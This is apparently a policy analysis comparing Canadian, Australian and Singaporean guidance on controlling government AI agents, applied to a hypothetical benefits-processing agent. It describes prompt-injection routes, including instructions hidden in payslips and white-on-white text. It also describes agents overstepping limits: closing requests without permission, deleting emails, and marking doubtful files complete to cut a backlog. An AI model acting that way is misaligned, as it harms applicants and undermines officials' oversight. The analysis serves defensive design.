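The Government of Canada's guide on agents explains four levels of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At level 2, the system picks a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3, it schedules the meeting itself on a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. At level 4, it also watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

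These levels are separate from the questionnaire's impact levels, and the Government attaches no duties to them. They describe single actions better than whole systems. The benefits agent is at level 2 when it drafts a refusal letter for an officer, but at about level 3 when it emails an applicant without approval. If it also followed up with people who hadn't replied and extended their deadlines, it would be at level 4. A department that gave the whole agent one level would probably choose 2 because an officer makes the final decision, but that level would not reflect the emails the agent sends without approval.

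### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

The Government of Canada adds two principles for agents to its existing ones for generative AI. One of them, bounded autonomy, means tight limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. By default, the agent should only be able to read and draft. The department should give it permission to send or update something only for the step that needs it, cap how often it can act, and show users a short list of what the agent can and cannot do.

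The most useful limit on the benefits agent might be on which data it can access. If it can open only the file of the applicant whose case it is handling, an instruction hidden in a payslip can't make it copy another applicant's medical report into an email.

The second principle, recoverability, means that people can pause the agent, stop it and return its work to a safe state. The agent's actions should go into a log it cannot change, and the stop switch should be outside the agent. Departments should design for the possibility that the agent, its tools or its passwords will eventually be compromised. They should also pause an agent when the official responsible for it leaves, unless someone else formally takes over.

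Under the guide's approval rule, a person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something before the agent takes it. The only exceptions are actions that are both demonstrably low in expected impact and trivially reversible. The table applies the rule to the three actions the benefits agent takes on each application.

| Action | Low impact? | Easy to reverse? | Approval needed? |
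|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a recommendation | Yes, if an officer then works through the case | Yes | No |
| Updates the status | No, if this puts the application on hold | Yes | Yes |
| Emails the applicant | Usually | No | Yes |

This is a better rule than any in Canada's questionnaire because it covers each action, not only the decision. But two details would weaken it in a benefits office. The first is that, for each tool call, the Government recommends recording the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information passed to the tool, but the actual values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires them. This protects privacy, but a log entry of "email sent, one address, one message" would not show that the email went to the applicant's former partner. The department should decide before launch that oversight requires recording the address.

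Under the guidance, departments should reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the law does. The list doesn't include changes to the model or the agent's written instructions, so a manager who adds a line about the backlog to those instructions would not trigger a reassessment. The Government warns that quality can drift as configurations change, and it suggests spot checks and occasionally having experts do the agent's work by hand for comparison.

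A department can also ignore the guide without breaching the directive. If it follows the guide and restricts the agent's tools, it gets no credit for this in the questionnaire.

### Two Canadian case studies

The Government of Canada illustrates its principles with two short cases. It gives no department, dates or figures for either, so they are more useful as worked examples than as evidence.

In the first scenario, an agent drafts replies to service requests and routes them to staff. During a surge in demand, it starts closing requests without permission, so some clients get incomplete service. This happens because the ticketing system automatically marks a request as resolved after certain replies or routing steps. In the version with good safeguards, the agent can only draft replies and cannot change a request's status. It pauses itself if it triggers a closure, and staff have already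 tested a simple way to reopen the affected requests.

The surge still leads to closures in the good version. The Government counts the case as a success because staff notice at once and reopen everything. That is fair, but the limit on permissions still failed, and being able to undo the closures made up for it. The same could happen in a benefits office. If the case system puts an application on hold whenever someone saves a note containing the words "document missing", an agent that can only save notes can delay a payment. The department therefore has to test what each permission does in the connected systems, not just read the list of permissions.

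In the second case, which covers prompt injection, an agent that scans documents follows instructions hidden in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the safer version, staff test the agent with misleading text before launch. The agent has read-only access and a short list of permitted actions, such as adding a tag or raising an alert, and it can't share anything externally by default. Staff also strip each document to plain text, without links or scripts.

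The list of permitted actions is the most reliable of these measures. Stripping a document to plain text would leave in any sentence written in white on a white background and make it look like the rest of the text. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions helps only if the agent does so.

### What Australia requires and what it recommends

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian Government on technology, published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June. The addendum describes the new text as "best practice guidance" that agencies are expected to apply. Criteria in the standard are either required or recommended, and an agency must satisfy the required ones to meet the standard. The explanatory notes under each criterion are optional unless the standard specifies otherwise (Digital Transformation Agency,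 2026).

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A person accountable for the agent's decisions; people in or on the loop; explanations of how the system decides | A layer of software that assigns tasks and handles errors |
| Design | Defined goals and order of tasks; guardrails and constraints; fail-safes | A choice of tools for each agent; defined decision points |
| Testing | Unexpected inputs; use of tools; the agent's surroundings; its memory | |
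| Tools in use | | Necessary access only, execution limits and audit logs |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring of each agent | A "control tower" that shows every agent at work |
| Memory | | Rules on what the agent stores and for how long |
| End of use | Secure decommissioning | |

Agencies must monitor an agent continuously, but the Digital Transformation Agency, surprisingly, only recommends the execution limits and audit logs that would make monitoring easier. Its page on design also puts approvals for high-impact tools in the notes to a recommended criterion. The page does require agencies to identify guardrails, and its notes on access address some of the same controls. An agency could still meet the required design criteria with fewer hard limits than Canada advises.

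The oversight criterion leaves agencies a similar choice. In a background section, the Digital Transformation Agency gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of actions that a person should approve in advance. But the criterion itself accepts either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight, so an agency could let the benefits agent send every email while an officer watches a screen. At 3,000 consequential calls in a 7.5-hour day, the officer would see one every nine seconds on average.

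The notes to the monitoring criterion mention goal drift. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests checking that an agent's behaviour stays consistent with its set goals and that it acts only within its permitted scope. Scope is fairly easy to check because a program can compare the agent's actions with a list of permitted ones. Consistency with goals is harder to check. If a manager tells an agent to reduce the backlog and it then marks doubtful files complete, its behaviour is consistent with the goal it was set. Monitoring would find a problem only if somebody had also written down that every complete file must contain proof of income.

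The testing criteria cover more of what can go wrong with an agent than Canada's peer review checklist does. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests measuring how often each agent completes its task, whether it picks the right tool, and whether it passes the right information to that tool. For the benefits agent, that information would include the email address. Agencies also have to test for attacks on the agent, much as the six cybersecurity agencies advised in May. But the criteria include no pass mark or minimum number of runs, so an agency could comply after 20 tests or 20,000.

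The rules on memory should be more than recommendations. If the benefits agent remembers from one application that a landlord forged rent receipts, it might treat receipts from the landlord's other tenants as suspect. Each tenant's file would look normal, and none of the tenants could find out why. The simplest protection is to wipe the agent's memory after every application.

When agencies retire an agent, they must shut it down securely. The Digital Transformation Agency adds that they should properly remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources. Removing a benefits agent's logs too early would destroy evidence that applicants need for appeals, so Canada's advice to archive the required records first is safer.

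### How Australia rates the risk

The addendum covers how to build and run an agent. A separate policy determines whether an agency has to assess the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must implement that policy's assessment requirement by 15 December 2026, and its *AI use case impact assessment* gives them until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses.

The policy covers a use of AI that meets any one of several conditions listed in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The benefits agent meets at least three. It materially influences administrative decisions, it uses personal data, and its outputs can significantly affect members of the public without human review. The last condition suits agents well because it covers the email about a missing document even if nobody regards it as a decision.

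The agency first rates eight categories of risk by likelihood and consequence. The method is almost the reverse of Canada's in three respects. The highest single rating becomes the overall rating, so low ratings in other categories can't offset a high privacy risk. Assessors who are unsure choose the higher rating, whereas Canada counts an unknown answer as low risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* also tells them to rate the risk before any new controls, so promised controls can't lower the rating as they can under Canada's 15 per cent deduction.

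If every category is low, the assessment can end there. Otherwise the agency must complete a full assessment, abandon the project, or change its scope or function until the rating is low. The third option gives agencies a good reason to limit what their agents can do. An agency that removes the benefits agent's email tool has changed the project's function and may get a lower privacy rating. A promise not to use the tool should not earn the same credit. The assessment is based on the "intended" scope, which an agency could narrow on paper, but assessors must also consider misuse and other departures from expected use, so they should still count a tool that remains connected.

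The addendum's safeguards become relevant later, when the agency describes its tests, monitoring and ability to switch the system off. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values* page explains the final step, in which the assessing agency lists each medium or high risk, the controls it will apply, and how they change the rating. The revised rating is the residual risk. The two documents are only loosely linked, since the guidance for the tool is six months older than the addendum and its examples of AI technology don't include agents.

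If a system's risk is rated high before controls, a board or senior executive must govern it and review it at least once a year. GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026) reports that a committee of six senior officials will give non-binding advice on new uses with a high residual risk (the risk that remains after controls), and on any others that an agency identifies as especially sensitive, complex or novel. An agency that is confident in its own controls can rate the residual risk as medium and may never consult the committee, even though that confidence is the most useful thing for an outsider to question.

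Australia's rule on changes is broader than the one in Canada's guide. Agencies must check and update an assessment after a material change in a system's "scope, usage or operation". "Usage" would cover officers who start summarising benefit files with an agent bought to write minutes, and "operation" could cover the manager's new instruction. Agencies should also watch for changes by vendors and could use the contract to require vendors to disclose them.

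The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* exempts an early experiment from the policy only if it does not commit the agency running it to anything, does not risk harming anyone and creates no privacy or security risk. A trial on fifty real applications would not qualify. For AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's standard also bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy.

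An Australian agency also generally needs express authority in legislation before it can automate an administrative decision under an Act. If the agency wanted the benefits agent to make refusals instead of recommending them, filling in the form again would not be enough.

### Singapore's two dimensions

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees Singapore's technology and media industries, released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, though IMDA also took feedback from government bodies, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement of the first version by the digital ministry (MDDI).

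IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which determine whether it can reach only a closed test environment, the organisation's own systems or outside ones, and whether it can change what it finds there. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a programming agent, and the table shows it for four versions of the benefits agent.

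| | Follows a fixed procedure | Uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Can only read** | Fetches five listed documents | Decides which folders to search and what to put in the summary |
| **Can change or send things** | Sends a standard email if a listed document is absent | Decides whether a bank letter is good enough, then writes its own email |

Two dimensions are more useful than a single scale because a department can adjust them separately. The version described throughout is in the bottom right cell and is the riskiest. Moving one cell to the left removes only the judgement, while moving one cell up removes only the email. An agent in the upper right cell can still do harm, since even an agent that only reads can leave the brother's transfer out of its summary.

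IMDA then lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. The first group includes access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions are reversible. The second includes the complexity of the task and dependence on an outside vendor. Access to external systems belongs to both groups, because an agent can leak data to them and pick up hostile instructions from them.

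One of IMDA's examples contrasts an agent that reads an internal knowledge base, maintained by trusted staff, with one that reads the open web. This could mislead a benefits office, because the benefits agent reads only internal folders but strangers wrote many of the documents in them. An assessor should ask who can supply the text the agent reads, wherever that text is stored.

IMDA also published a study in May on deploying OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also recommends that testers attempt forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions hold. IMDA prefers several agents with narrow roles to one with unrestricted access, but acknowledges that agents working together can misunderstand each other or pursue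 conflicting goals.

### The measures applied to the benefits agent

A department could combine these measures. The last column of the table shows whether each would limit harm even if nobody realised that something had gone wrong.

| Measure | Setting for the benefits agent | Works if nobody notices the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Opens only the current applicant's file; emails only the address on record; cannot delete anything or release payments | Yes |
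| Approval | An officer confirms non-standard emails and any status that puts an application on hold | Partly; the action waits, but the officer may approve a mistake |
| Log | A separate system records every call, the address used and every refused attempt | No |
| Stop | A program pauses the agent at a set number of emails per hour; any officer can also stop it | Only for faults that exceed the limit |
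| Reassessment | Triggered by a change to the model, tools, data, permissions or instructions | Only if software detects the change |

The entry about refused attempts comes from WA Government's *ADR 011* (2026), a rule for Western Australia's state agencies. It lists denials, along with tool calls and outputs, among the records agencies should keep as evidence. Recording denials takes little extra work and is valuable. If the benefits agent tries to email an unknown address and the software blocks it, no harm results, but the attempt may be the first sign of a prompt injection or a fault in the model.

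Restricting an agent's permissions protects against all four causes of surprising behaviour discussed at the start. An agent that is blocked from emailing unfamiliar addresses can't do so even if it misreads a letter, behaves differently from one run to the next, follows instructions in a document, or finds a shortcut. The department doesn't have to know which cause it is guarding against, but it has to enforce the limit in the email system rather than in the agent's instructions.

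Limits on volume are nearly as robust, but they stop only large faults. The benefits agent sends about 133 emails an hour. A cap of 150 an hour would stop a runaway agent from sending thousands, like the one that made 15,000 paid calls in an hour. But it would not stop an agent from wrongly marking 50 files complete every day, because 50 is well within its normal workload.

The stop switch's usefulness depends on how quickly somebody notices a fault. The agent makes about 400 consequential calls an hour, so if an officer notices a fault and stops the agent within ten minutes, it will have made up to about 67 more calls, not all of them wrong. If the first sign is a successful appeal 60 working days later, an agent that mishandles 50 files a day will have mishandled 3,000. The log is more important in the second case, because the department can use it to find which files to reopen.

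An automatic kill switch needs the same independence as a manual one. The Digital Transformation Agency describes a supervisor agent that pauses work for approvals and triggers a kill switch when a threshold is breached. This could be a useful extra check, but a second language model could misread the same document or follow the same hidden instruction as the first. The department should therefore use an ordinary program to enforce the basic limits.

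### Actions that nobody can undo

For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Canada suggests previews, human approval and ways to correct or withdraw what the agent has done. It also advises departments to have lawyers identify uses for which an agent is inappropriate because its actions can't be fully undone.

An easier option for many messages is to delay them. If the department holds every email for an hour before sending it, an officer who stops the agent can cancel up to 133 that are still waiting. If an email only asks the applicant to log in to her account, the department can also withdraw the message from the account until she reads it. Neither approach helps if nobody notices the mistake in time.

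Reversing other actions corrects the record but not all of their effects on people. Correcting a wrong status doesn't make up for the six weeks the applicant spent waiting or refund the late fee on her rent. The one detailed example of risk tiers in the part of Singapore's framework on choosing suitable uses has the same problem. Dayos, a software company, classes password resets and access requests as low-severity and fully reversible, so its agent handles them without an engineer. The company can cancel access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but it can't undo what that person read in the meantime. A department should therefore rate how reversible an action's effects on people are, as well as whether the database entry can be changed back.

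### Harm within the permissions

Actions that the agent has to be able to take are harder to control. The benefits agent's job includes marking files complete, and permissions cannot limit it to the right files because the department has delegated the judgement of which files are complete to the agent.

An ordinary program can narrow the gap by refusing to accept "complete" unless the file contains something under each required heading. That would prevent the agent from skipping a missing payslip, but the agent could still file the bank letter under "proof of income", and the program would accept it. The department could let the agent propose a status and have an officer set it, but it would then be relying on approval again, which is weak when officers are short of time.

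The recommendations are similar. An agent with exactly the right permissions could still count the brother's $400 as income, or never open the folder that holds proof of the woman's rent.

Under the guidance, the department can catch these faults only through testing, monitoring and human review, which all depend on someone recognising the error. Bounded autonomy is therefore much better at preventing spectacular failures than wrong decisions that look like ordinary work, which are probably more common in a benefits office.

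### The cost in lost usefulness

Under a strict reading of Canada's approval rule, officers would have to confirm 1,000 emails and 1,000 status updates a day. At two minutes each, this would take 67 hours, the daily work of nine officers. Skipping approval for the 900 emails that use a fixed template would save 30 of those hours, but the rule doesn't allow it because even a harmless email can't be reversed. An exception for standard messages with no personal details would be sensible. The guide is not binding, so a department can make this exception and record its reasons.

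The department could also treat full approval as a temporary stage, since Canada suggests widening an agent's permissions as experience grows. Checking every email for the first three days would take officers 100 hours and cover 3,000 emails. If they found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the rate of faulty emails would be about one in a thousand, with the same caveats as for any set of tests that finds no faults. The department would have to repeat the exercise in a busy week and after a change of model, but this would take much less time than approving every email indefinitely.

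Dayos uses an agent for internal IT requests but still needs engineers for about 40 per cent of them, according to the company's own account in IMDA's framework. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the solution. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. The company replaced its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

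A benefits office should expect a smaller gain. A password reset is routine and the user can tell at once whether it worked, but a benefits applicant may not find out for weeks that the agent has misread her file. Dayos' three tests are how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether human oversight is feasible. By those tests, refusals would belong in one of the two higher tiers.

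Sometimes it is best not to use an agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to outline alternatives that don't use AI, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. An ordinary program could check for blank fields and send the standard email about them. The department could then use the agent only for documents that need reading, and would have fewer of its actions to approve.

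### Evidence that the measures work

None of the three governments gives results showing how much these measures reduce harm. Canada's cases include no figures. Dayos reports its savings and the share of requests in each tier, but not how many requests its agent got wrong or how many errors its audits found. Australia tested an early draft of its assessment tool with volunteer agencies in late 2024 and used the findings to revise it. But the trial took place well before the addendum, and it tested a form for assessing AI, not the controls on an agent.

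This matters less for measures that are easy to test. For example, a few attempted payments will confirm that an agent has no power to release money. It matters more for approval, monitoring and stop switches, which depend on how busy people behave. The experiments on human review described earlier give little reason for optimism about these measures.

The Government of Canada suggests three simple measures of recoverability: the time it takes to pause an agent, the time it takes to fix the problem, and the number of cases affected. A department could gather its own evidence on these by running a drill in which someone secretly gives 20 files the wrong status in a test copy while the agent is working. Suppose staff take 40 minutes to notice, one minute to stop the agent and two hours to restore the files, but find only 17 of the 20. The stop switch is then good enough, and the department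 should spend its money on detecting faults and tracing the files they affect.
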